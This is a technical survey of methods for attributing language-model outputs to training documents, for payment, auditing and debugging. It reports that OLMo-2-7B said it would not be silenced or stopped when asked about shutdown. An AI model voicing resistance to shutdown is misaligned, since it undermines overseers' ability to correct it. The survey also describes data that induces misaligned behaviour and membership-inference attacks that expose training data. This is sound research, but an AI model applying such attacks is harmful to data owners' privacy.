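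Data Banzhaf does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. In the example with A, A′ and B, it gives each a score of 3. With a third copy of A, it gives 1.5 to each copy and 3 to B, which adds up to 7.5 although the set is worth 9. A payer could scale the scores up to total 9, but this would pay B more than 3 for a contribution of exactly 3.

KNN-Shapley computes exact Shapley values without retraining by switching to a simpler model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item using the labels of the K training items closest to it. For text or images, distance is measured between embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar items get similar lists.

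*Threshold KNN-Shapley* explains how to calculate the values for one test item. The program sorts the n training items by distance, values the farthest one, and works inwards. With K = 1, and counting an empty training set as worth zero, the steps are

φₙ = cₙ/n and φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/i,

where cᵢ is 1 if the i-th nearest item has the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. Take three training items, where the nearest and farthest have the correct label and the middle one does not. The farthest item gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These add up to 1, the score of the full set. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as n log n, and the program adds up the values over all test items.

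These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but they may be wrong for the model the developer sells. Calculating them also requires a correct label for each test item, so the method is better suited to sorting medical images than to paying data suppliers for a chatbot's answers.

### Credit during a single training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to substitute models in general. They also object to retraining, because it measures a document's average contribution to the models that the training procedure could produce rather than to the one model that exists. Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, assigns credit while that model trains.

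At each training step, the program updates the model on a small batch of documents, and the loss on a validation set (test material chosen in advance) changes. In-Run Data Shapley divides this change among the documents in the batch. By the linearity axiom, a document's total value is the sum of its values over all steps. The simplest version is TracIn applied at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. A more accurate version subtracts a term for overlap within the batch. It credits document z with a fall in validation loss of

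η g_valᵀ g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H g_batch,

where g_val and g_z are the validation and document gradients, g_batch is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and H is the Hessian of the validation loss.

In the earlier example with an output of 3 and a test number of 6, TracIn credited the 10 with a fall in loss of 8.4 instead of the real 6.44. The extra term subtracts 1.96, which makes the estimate exact. If the batch contains two copies of the 10, they move the output to 5.8 and cut the loss from 9 to 0.04. TracIn would credit each copy with 8.4, a total of almost twice the real fall. The corrected formula gives each copy 4.48, and the two add up to the real fall of 8.96.

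The copies share credit equally only if they are in the same batch. If the program uses one copy and then the other, the first cuts the loss by 6.44 and the second by only 2.33. Two contributors with identical documents would get very different pay because of the random order of the training data. Over several passes through the data, or many documents per contributor, some of this difference would average out.

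The simplest version takes about as long as normal training, and the corrected version takes about twice as long. Wang and colleagues tested both on GPT2-small. About 16% of the documents in a carefully filtered dataset had negative values, and a new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

When the validation set was a mathematical text, scientific papers from the arXiv repository got a far larger share of the credit than their share of the data. The choice of validation set therefore affects who gets paid. Because the developer has to make that choice before training starts, the method can't directly value the data's contribution to answers that users request after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and using them to approximate these values later.

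The choice of optimiser matters here, as it does for TracIn. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same network trained on the same data with plain gradient descent and with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Shapley values estimated by retraining on random subsets had a correlation of only 0.058 between the two optimisers, though some of that disagreement could be sampling noise. The paper's version of In-Run Data Shapley for Adam gave values that had a correlation above 0.99 with measured contributions, while training ran at about 95% of its normal speed.

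### Learning effects from many subsets

Shapley and Banzhaf values average what a document adds to subsets. A datamodel instead predicts how the model would behave after training on any given subset. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. They train many models on random subsets, record each model's output on one test example, and fit a linear formula:

predicted output = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the documents i in the subset.

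The weight wᵢ is document i's attribution score for that test example. Fitting this formula to all eight subsets of A, A′ and B, counting each subset equally, gives every document a weight of 3, the same as its Banzhaf value, and sets w₀ to 1.5. The predictions are all off by 1.5 because a sum of separate effects can't represent a second copy adding nothing. For example, the formula predicts 4.5 for A alone, which is worth 6, and 10.5 for the full set, which is worth 9.

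Datamodels also require very many training runs. Sung Min Park and colleagues, in *TRAK* (2023), compared their gradient method with datamodel scores from 50,000 small image classifiers. The task was to find training images whose removal would make a classifier get a test image wrong. TRAK did about as well using 100 models.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the retrained models with small adjustments to a single model, whose original parameters stay fixed. It splits the training data into overlapping subsets and learns one adjustment, called a steering operator, for each subset. An operator reads the model's internal activations and shifts the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *STRIDE* trains each operator to improve predictions on the documents in its subset while leaving predictions on other documents nearly unchanged. It also pushes the operators'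 effects to add up, as the linear formula requires.

To attribute an answer, the program applies each operator in turn and records how much the loss on the answer changes. It then looks for a small set of documents that would explain all the changes. If only one of seven documents affected an answer, three subsets would be enough to identify it, as long as each document belonged to a different combination of subsets. STRIDE's largest test applied the same principle to about 11.4 million documents, using 1,000 subsets. The method depends on only a few documents affecting each answer. If thousands each contributed a little, the calculation would tend to credit a few and give the rest zero, which is a serious problem if the scores determine pay.

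Improving predictions on a subset also differs from retraining without that subset. Dagli and colleagues describe their operators as mimicking retraining, but fit them without using retrained models. Only a comparison with real retraining can show how closely the operators match it. In the pretraining tests, that comparison gave an average correlation between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than for the rival methods.

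### Matching the text

Text matching needs only an output and a collection of documents, not the model. The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the output. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less, and the score adjusts for the document's length. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) uses BM25 as a baseline because it shows how well surface similarity alone performs. Embedding similarity instead compares the embeddings of the output and the document, so it can match "the physician was late" with "the doctor did not arrive on time".

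OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for exact matches to text in the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The search is fast because the system has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there. It can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

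For each position in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that starts there, stays within one sentence, and also occurs in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words, at most one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents with BM25.

Small changes in wording can defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

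Exact matches can also miss the important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which accounts for some of this difference.

An exact match is strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, and OLMoTrace also displays the surrounding text. Liu and colleagues warn that this could expose personal information and copyrighted material. Since OLMo's training data is already public, the search makes such material easier to find but reveals nothing secret. If a company offered the same search over its private training data, any user could confirm that a passage was in it, which is often impossible with the model alone.

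### Finding the source that supports an answer

A document can share an answer's topic, names and wording without containing the fact in question. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark in *DataDignity*, a Microsoft project, to test whether attribution methods can distinguish such documents from ones that contain the fact. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist, so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They also made paraphrases of these articles, new texts built around the same facts, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and style but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

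The researchers continued training nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this material. They then asked questions about the articles, either plainly or disguised by replacing words, adding role-play, surrounding the question with irrelevant text, or asking indirectly. An attribution method had to rank the documents by how well they supported each answer. It succeeded if a valid source was in its top ten.

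The best of eleven text-matching methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. SteerFuse, which combines embedding similarity with a signal from the model's activations, reached 42.3%. ScoringModel, a small network trained on known pairs of answers and sources, reached 52.2%.

| Type of question | Best text matching | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
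|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Replaced words | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Training on anti-documents pushes ScoringModel to match the fact and not just the topic, but its success rate on indirect questions is still too low to rely on in an audit. It was also trained on thousands of answers whose sources were known, and a developer would not have such answers for ordinary web text.

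The benchmark counts any valid version of an article as correct, original or paraphrase. The models trained on several versions, so nobody knows which one they learned the fact from. If a different person had written each version, a correct result wouldn't show whom to pay. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive claim about cause.

### When the cause and the supporting source differ

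An experiment in *TRAK* provides the clearest evidence that causing an answer differs from supporting it. Park and colleagues trained a small language model on short encyclopaedia abstracts that other researchers had labelled with the facts each one states. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the abstracts that state a given fact. BM25 scored 0.77 and TRAK 0.42, on a scale where 1 means that a correct abstract always comes first.

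The researchers then removed the abstracts that each method had picked and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 10% without BM25's picks, 12% without the abstracts labelled as stating the facts, and 34% without TRAK's picks. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from several sources or learn from sentence patterns. For example, a model could learn from a sentence about a Bulgarian to call someone from Korea "Korean". Labelling errors may also have contributed, though the researchers think these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

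Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same split in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their gradient method, TrackStar, found passages that changed the model more. One extra training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for one chosen by BM25. This test favours gradient methods, because a gradient predicts the effect of such a step. Park and colleagues' retraining is stronger evidence, though it used a much smaller model.

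When a model answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The listing doesn't support the answer, and a royalty based on it would be hard to explain to a journalist who had written about the Munich orchestra. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieves state the fact more often as models get larger and train for longer, but a large gap remained in their largest model.

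A document can also support an answer without having any effect of its own. In the example with A and A′, both copies match the answer equally well, but removing either one alone changes nothing. In a similar case, Dagli and colleagues planted mathematics problems from a well-known test in a model's training data. AirRep, a similarity method, found 89.8% of the planted copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for those it had not. Finding a copy is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a text was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model learned anything from it.

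## How reliable attribution is on large models

An attribution method scores every document, even when the scores are wrong. Researchers can check the scores by changing the training data and retraining the model, or by planting documents whose role they already know. In checks on models with up to a few billion parameters, high-scoring documents are often relevant, but the scores predict the results of retraining inconsistently and sometimes very poorly. Nobody appears to have published such a check on a leading commercial model.

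### Ways to test a score

The most direct test of an attribution score is to remove the document, retrain, and compare the measured effect with the score. Random variation between training runs can hide that effect. Researchers avoid most of this variation by repeating the original run with the same starting parameters and document order, skipping the document only at the step that used it. The result then applies only to that run, and the document might have a different effect if the same data were shuffled differently. These leave-one-out tests also favor methods that give near-zero scores to both copies of a duplicated document, because removing one copy has little effect while the other remains.

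The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about groups of documents. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's behavior by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behavior. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

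This test covers all of the data, not just the top of the ranking, but the result can depend on the size of the subsets. In the earlier example, A and A′ are copies worth 6 together or alone, and B adds 3, so their leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 3. For subsets of two documents, these scores predict 0 for the two copies and 3 for either copy with B. The real values are 6, 9 and 9, so the correlation is 1. For single documents, the scores predict 0, 0 and 3, but the real values are 6, 6 and 3, so the correlation is −1.

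Researchers can test a ranking with less compute by removing all the top-ranked documents at once and retraining the model. For comparison, they also retrain it without the same number of random documents. If removing the top-ranked documents changes the model more, that group mattered, though some documents in it may have had no effect. Otherwise, either the ranking was wrong or the model learned the same thing from the remaining data.

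Researchers can also train a model on invented facts and check whether attribution finds the documents that state them. They already know which documents those are, so they can check the answer without retraining the model. But invented facts are tidier than ordinary web text, and a method can find the source of a fact without correctly measuring how much that source affected the model.

### Predicting the results of retraining

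Linear datamodeling scores for pretraining are low. Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the pretraining data for each model and 500 test passages. STRIDE's average scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, with 0.17 on the largest model. LoGra scored between 0.11 and 0.13, and a keyword method that doesn't use the model scored between 0.08 and 0.10.

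If predicted and measured effects both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.17 means the predictions put about 56% of pairs of subsets in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some scores were higher on a fine-tuned 500-million-parameter model, up to 0.40 for STRIDE and 0.46 for AirRep, but those two figures come from a dataset tested on only five subsets.

Methods that follow the training run can do much better on a narrower question, the effect of skipping one document at one training step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared predictions of this effect with exact reruns. They separated three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, approximations within the formula, and small differences in how computer chips round numbers, which mattered little.

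The largest mismatch was in the optimiser. For models trained with AdamW, the table shows how well the usual formula and Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence each correlate, by rank, with the measured effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
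| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each training step as linear. The error is larger when the steps are larger, and it accumulates over the steps that come after the model trains on a document. A lower learning rate therefore makes attribution more accurate, but developers choose the learning rate to get a good model. Scores are also less reliable for documents used early in training, because more steps follow them. If a developer paid contributors by these scores, the random order of the data would affect how accurately each one was paid.

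Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error in a document's score without retraining. The estimates correlated with the actual size of the error at 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could at least flag the least reliable scores.

The 0.84 for GPT-2 still can't be compared with STRIDE's 0.17, because an exact rerun removes most of the randomness of training and changes one step, while the subset test changes much of the data. A contributor who asks what their work was worth to the developer probably means something closer to what the subset test measures.

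### Removing the top-ranked data

Attribution passed a removal test in a study of grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained five language models with about 67 million parameters each and used influence functions to rank sentences for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained.

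Removing a pattern's influential sentences reduced accuracy on that pattern more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern in all five models, with a median extra fall of about 12 percentage points. The effect was also specific to the pattern. Removing a pattern's own influential sentences cut accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another pattern cut it by 0.3.

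Attribution mostly failed the same kind of test on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) describes fine-tuning OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples to make it behave like a chatbot. Rosser and Lee ranked the examples for seven behaviours, such as using bold type, leaning liberal, or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining worked no better than removing random examples. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

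Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning brings out a chatbot persona the model had already learned during earlier training. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, which fits this explanation. They used a shortened version of fine-tuning that took less compute, so a full run might give different results. But if they are right, no ranking of the fine-tuning data could have passed the test, because the behaviours did not come from any small part of that data.

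In another test, the source of the model's misbehavior was known. The training data combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each attribution method then selected 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
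| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe of the model's activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC, the method that needed the most computation in the comparison, did little better than chance at fixing the model. A language model that just read each example did best. That approach works when a reader can recognise the fault, so it would help less if the harmful examples looked ordinary.

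Attribution may have chosen the right documents even when removing them has little effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the predicted direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had large effects in the intended direction.

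OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on a test of refusing harmful requests. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful for refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting those it ranked as most harmful. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten the same way. The ranking is useful to a developer because it found places where different data would change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the original examples contributed, which a payment would need to reflect.

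### Finding the right content

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the documents that attribution methods rank highly contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the other model got wrong, so the removed sentences had probably made the difference. They used three gradient methods to rank a sample of about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact.

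The results depended heavily on the subject. The best result was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" and 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it was 35% with one training set and 26% with another. To produce these rankings, the researchers compared each right answer with a matching wrong one, such as "the boy hurt herself". The right answer alone wasn't enough for two of the four grammatical patterns, and a chatbot's answers do not come with matching wrong ones.

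Some of the misses were reasonable, since a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". Others are harder to defend. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. In another count, 22% had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text, so a payment scheme with this flaw would reward people for submitting such fragments.

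In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures by changing one feature of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers then added irrelevant documents written in the same format as the questions, TRAK fell to nearly zero and EK-FAC also got worse.

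Well-known facts appear in many web documents, and much of the web looks like an answer to some question, so both conditions are common in real training data.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them. The usual loss also mutes the tokens that matter. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

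gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. When the model has learned a fact well enough to give the next token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the size of the other one. Attribution therefore plays down the very words that the model has learned best.

Attribution improved with two changes, using the log-odds gradient and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult case, a simple gradient method found 1% of the sources. It found 30% when it counted only the top ten tokens, 35% with the log-odds gradient, and 100% with both. Across six methods, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

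The improvement also appeared in a removal test on real facts, which used the same encyclopaedia abstracts that Park and colleagues had used for TRAK. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, the fall in accuracy grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Park and colleagues had reported a 34% fall for their own version of TRAK on this benchmark, so details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of method.

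These fixes suit facts that can be stated in a few words. Yu and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and the best number of tokens to keep differed between tasks. A developer working with ordinary web text would have no known answers to use in tuning that number.

### Why keyword search wins some tests and loses others

Keyword search does well when a question and its source share unusual words. In the test by Yu and colleagues, BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. In the test by Sindlinger and colleagues, it was perfect on reflexive pronouns, where the evidence is the word "himself".

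BM25 did worse than gradients on facts in the same study, partly because the researchers' queries contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 returned any sentence about France. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. So the choice of query can affect which method looks better, even with the same model and data.

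Results also depend on the test. Keyword search did worse than gradients in the removal test of *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiment. That test looked for data the model depended on, not documents that state a fact. Disagreements between other benchmarks are harder to explain because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the benchmarks differ in training data, questions and task all at once.

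### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, and each method ranked the same 1,000 documents for each test question.

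The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible, and the result was similar across models. Even two gradient-based methods, simple gradient similarity and influence functions, produced rankings with almost no correlation.

In a second test, which looked more encouraging, Schoenegger and Roth checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within the gradient family they often could, even when the full rankings were uncorrelated. But the test fits a separate prediction rule for each question, and that rule can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Good predictions with no average correlation suggest that two methods rank documents similarly for some questions and in nearly the opposite order for others. This much agreement may be enough to pick out documents that deserve a closer look,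 but it isn't enough to decide which of two people earned more.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a copyright suit, for example, the developer and the author suing it could each present a published method that favours their side. Choosing the method before anyone sees the results would limit this, though it wouldn't show that the chosen method was right.

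### Contributors who try to raise their scores

All tests so far assume that contributors supply data without thinking about their scores. Once scores determine pay, contributors have a reason to change what they submit.

A contributor can raise their total Shapley value by splitting a dataset between several accounts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two suppliers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one supplier splits their data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, each of the three accounts is worth 1/3 and that supplier gets 2/3. With nine accounts, they would get 9/10 and the other supplier's share would fall to 1/10, even though the data and the model are the same.

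Real data can work like this when one person owns both halves of a set of translations, or examples of two rare categories that are only useful together. Burnat and Davidson prove that no scheme can pay exact Shapley values to every account and also stop people from gaining by opening more accounts. Banzhaf values don't reward the split in this example, since the owner's total value stays at 1/2 with two accounts and falls to 3/8 with three, but they don't satisfy the efficiency axiom.

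Copying is easier to counter than splitting. Burnat and Davidson group identical and nearly identical documents and value each group as one unit. In tests on synthetic data, contributors who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with grouping. The payer has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as copies. A loose rule merges the work of honest contributors who wrote about the same thing, and a strict one misses paraphrases.

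Grouping similar data can't detect a contributor who divides their data among several accounts without overlap, because the parts needn't resemble each other. The payer would need evidence about who owns the accounts, such as identity checks or links between payment details. Preventing this kind of fraud therefore means collecting information that some contributors want to keep private.

A contributor can also craft data to get a higher score. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which participants keep their own data and send only model updates to a coordinator, who scores each participant. Hospitals might work this way to avoid sharing patient records. The researchers trained image classifiers with ten participants, one of whom sent manipulated updates.

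The manipulator had ranked last when honest but rose to between second and seventh place across nine combinations of dataset and model. In one case, their share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and rose in three of the nine cases, so the coordinator would have had little reason to suspect manipulation. A standard filter for unusual updates caught the manipulator at most 2% of the time, while picking a participant at random would succeed 10% of the time.

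Privacy makes this problem worse, because the coordinator cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious score. The experiments show that good model performance is no evidence that the credit is fair. However, they used small image models, and manipulating the score of a few documents among billions would be a different task.

### From tested models to deployed ones

The largest model in STRIDE's subset tests had 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, and leading companies generally don't publish the size of their models. Training datasets can also be much larger. OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, about 250 times as many as STRIDE's largest test model used.

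Researchers have computed attribution scores for larger models, but with weaker checks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A 2025 study by Ruis and others, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Dagli and colleagues ran STRIDE on a 32-billion-parameter model but checked the results only by eye. Neither Heo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run nor the 110-billion-parameter run with dattri-LLM included a retraining test.

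Testing a method by retraining the model on 256 subsets, each with half of the data, would take about as much computation as training the full model 128 times, so no company is likely to do it with its best model. Tests on planted documents take far less computation. They could be done on a deployed model's next fine-tuning run, but only the developer or someone with similar access could run them.

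There is little evidence on how attribution accuracy changes with model size. STRIDE's scores stayed roughly level as its test models grew fivefold. The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the relevant fact more often for larger models. Larger training sets also contain more repetition, and repetition made attribution worse in tests by Yu and colleagues. Any prediction that attribution gets better or worse between a billion parameters and a trillion would be a guess.

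### How much accuracy each use needs

Attribution can make many errors and still be useful for debugging. A developer can read the ten highest-ranked documents, form a theory about what went wrong, and test it by retraining. If three of the ten are relevant, the developer has spent only a few minutes on the other seven. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how well it supports decisions about pretraining, and that its distinctive value is explaining why some data helps. Current methods can meet that standard for some narrow behaviours. For broad ones such as tone or politics, the results from Rosser and Lee suggest that deleting the top-ranked data will often not have the effect the developer wanted.

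Auditors need to know a method's error rates, because a mistake can lead to a false accusation. Some document always ranks first, even when none of them mattered, so an auditor needs a threshold and an estimate of how often harmless documents exceed it. Auditors also need to know how often the method misses real sources. When Dagli and colleagues planted test problems in a model's training data, LoGra's most extreme scores included 62% of the planted copies, and adding STRIDE's raised this to 74%. Random selection would have found about 1%. These results are good enough to justify a closer look at a high-scoring document, but at least a quarter of the copies went undetected, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer didn't use someone's work.

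Payment is the most demanding use of attribution because it depends on the size of each score as well as the ranking. Some errors would average out over many answers. For example, if scores for a single answer had a correlation of 0.17 with contributors' true effects, averaging over 100 answers would raise the correlation to about 0.87, assuming the true effects were the same for every answer and the errors were independent. Paying for a large catalogue over many answers is therefore easier to justify than paying for one document's effect on one answer.

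But averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same people. Scores that undervalue well-learned or repeated facts, or favour short fragments, will do so in every answer. Present evidence doesn't support using individual scores to set individual pay without other safeguards. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in using document scores for copyright and credit.

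Inaccurate scores can still expose people. If a developer publishes the ten highest-scoring training documents for an answer, readers learn that all ten were in the training set, even if the ranking is no better than chance. A method can also be good at finding copies but poor at predicting the effects of retraining. LoGra found 62% of the planted problems, but its linear datamodeling score in the pretraining tests was only about 0.11 to 0.13.

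The published name may also be the wrong one. When Dagli and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B how it would respond to people trying to shut it down, the model answered that it would not be silenced or stopped. STRIDE traced this answer to a legal brief advising federal contractors on what to do during a US government shutdown. Publishing that result would have exposed the brief's author as a source of training data and led people to blame them for a defiant answer that the brief may have had nothing to do with.

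## What a trained model alone reveals about its training data

Someone who can query a model but has never seen an attribution score might still work out that a document was in the training set, which is membership inference, or get the model to reproduce the document's text, which is extraction. These attacks are the baseline for judging how much more a published attribution result reveals.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

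The loss test flags any document on which the model's loss is low, but loss also depends on how predictable the text is. The test can therefore flag a standard rental contract that the developer never used and miss an eccentric diary that the developer did use. When Carlini and colleagues ran this test on an image classifier, with a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of non-members (images not used in training), it identified no members. It was better at ruling images out, because the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

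Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, sets a separate standard for each document. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half with the document and half without it, and records each model's loss on the document. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the document and another to the losses of those that didn't. The last step is to measure the target model's loss and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

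Λ = p(loss | trained with the document) / p(loss | trained without it).

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct label instead of the loss, because the log-odds follow a bell curve more closely.

Suppose reference models have an average loss of 2.0 on the diary if they trained on it and 2.6 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the likelihood ratio is about 20. For the contract, suppose the averages are 1.00 and 1.05, with the same standard deviation. A target loss of 1.0 then gives a ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence. LiRA would therefore flag the diary first, while the loss test would flag the contract first because its loss is lower.

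With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members for a classifier that sorts everyday images into 10 categories and 27.6% for one with 100 categories. For a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences, it identified 1.4%. A version that needs less computation uses only reference models trained without the document and checks how unusual the target model's loss on the document would be among theirs. The attacker can train these models in advance and reuse them for any new document. This version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower.

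### The link between membership and self-influence

In the diary example, the average loss on the diary is 0.6 higher when models train without it. This gap is the diary's self-influence. *Membership inference* and attribution therefore use the same comparison between training with a document and training without it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this gap in loss to measure memorisation, and the same batch of models can also be used to measure each document's influence on other texts.

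Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, prove a general version of the link. Let T be a membership score that is never negative, and suppose the test flags a document when T is at least γ. Then

∫ [TPR(γ) − FPR(γ)] dγ = average of T with the document − average of T without it,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates for that document over many possible training runs. If T is a fixed ceiling minus the loss, the right-hand side is the self-influence. A document with no self-influence gives the loss test no advantage over guessing, averaged over all thresholds. LiRA could still learn something if training on the document changed the spread of the losses without changing their average.

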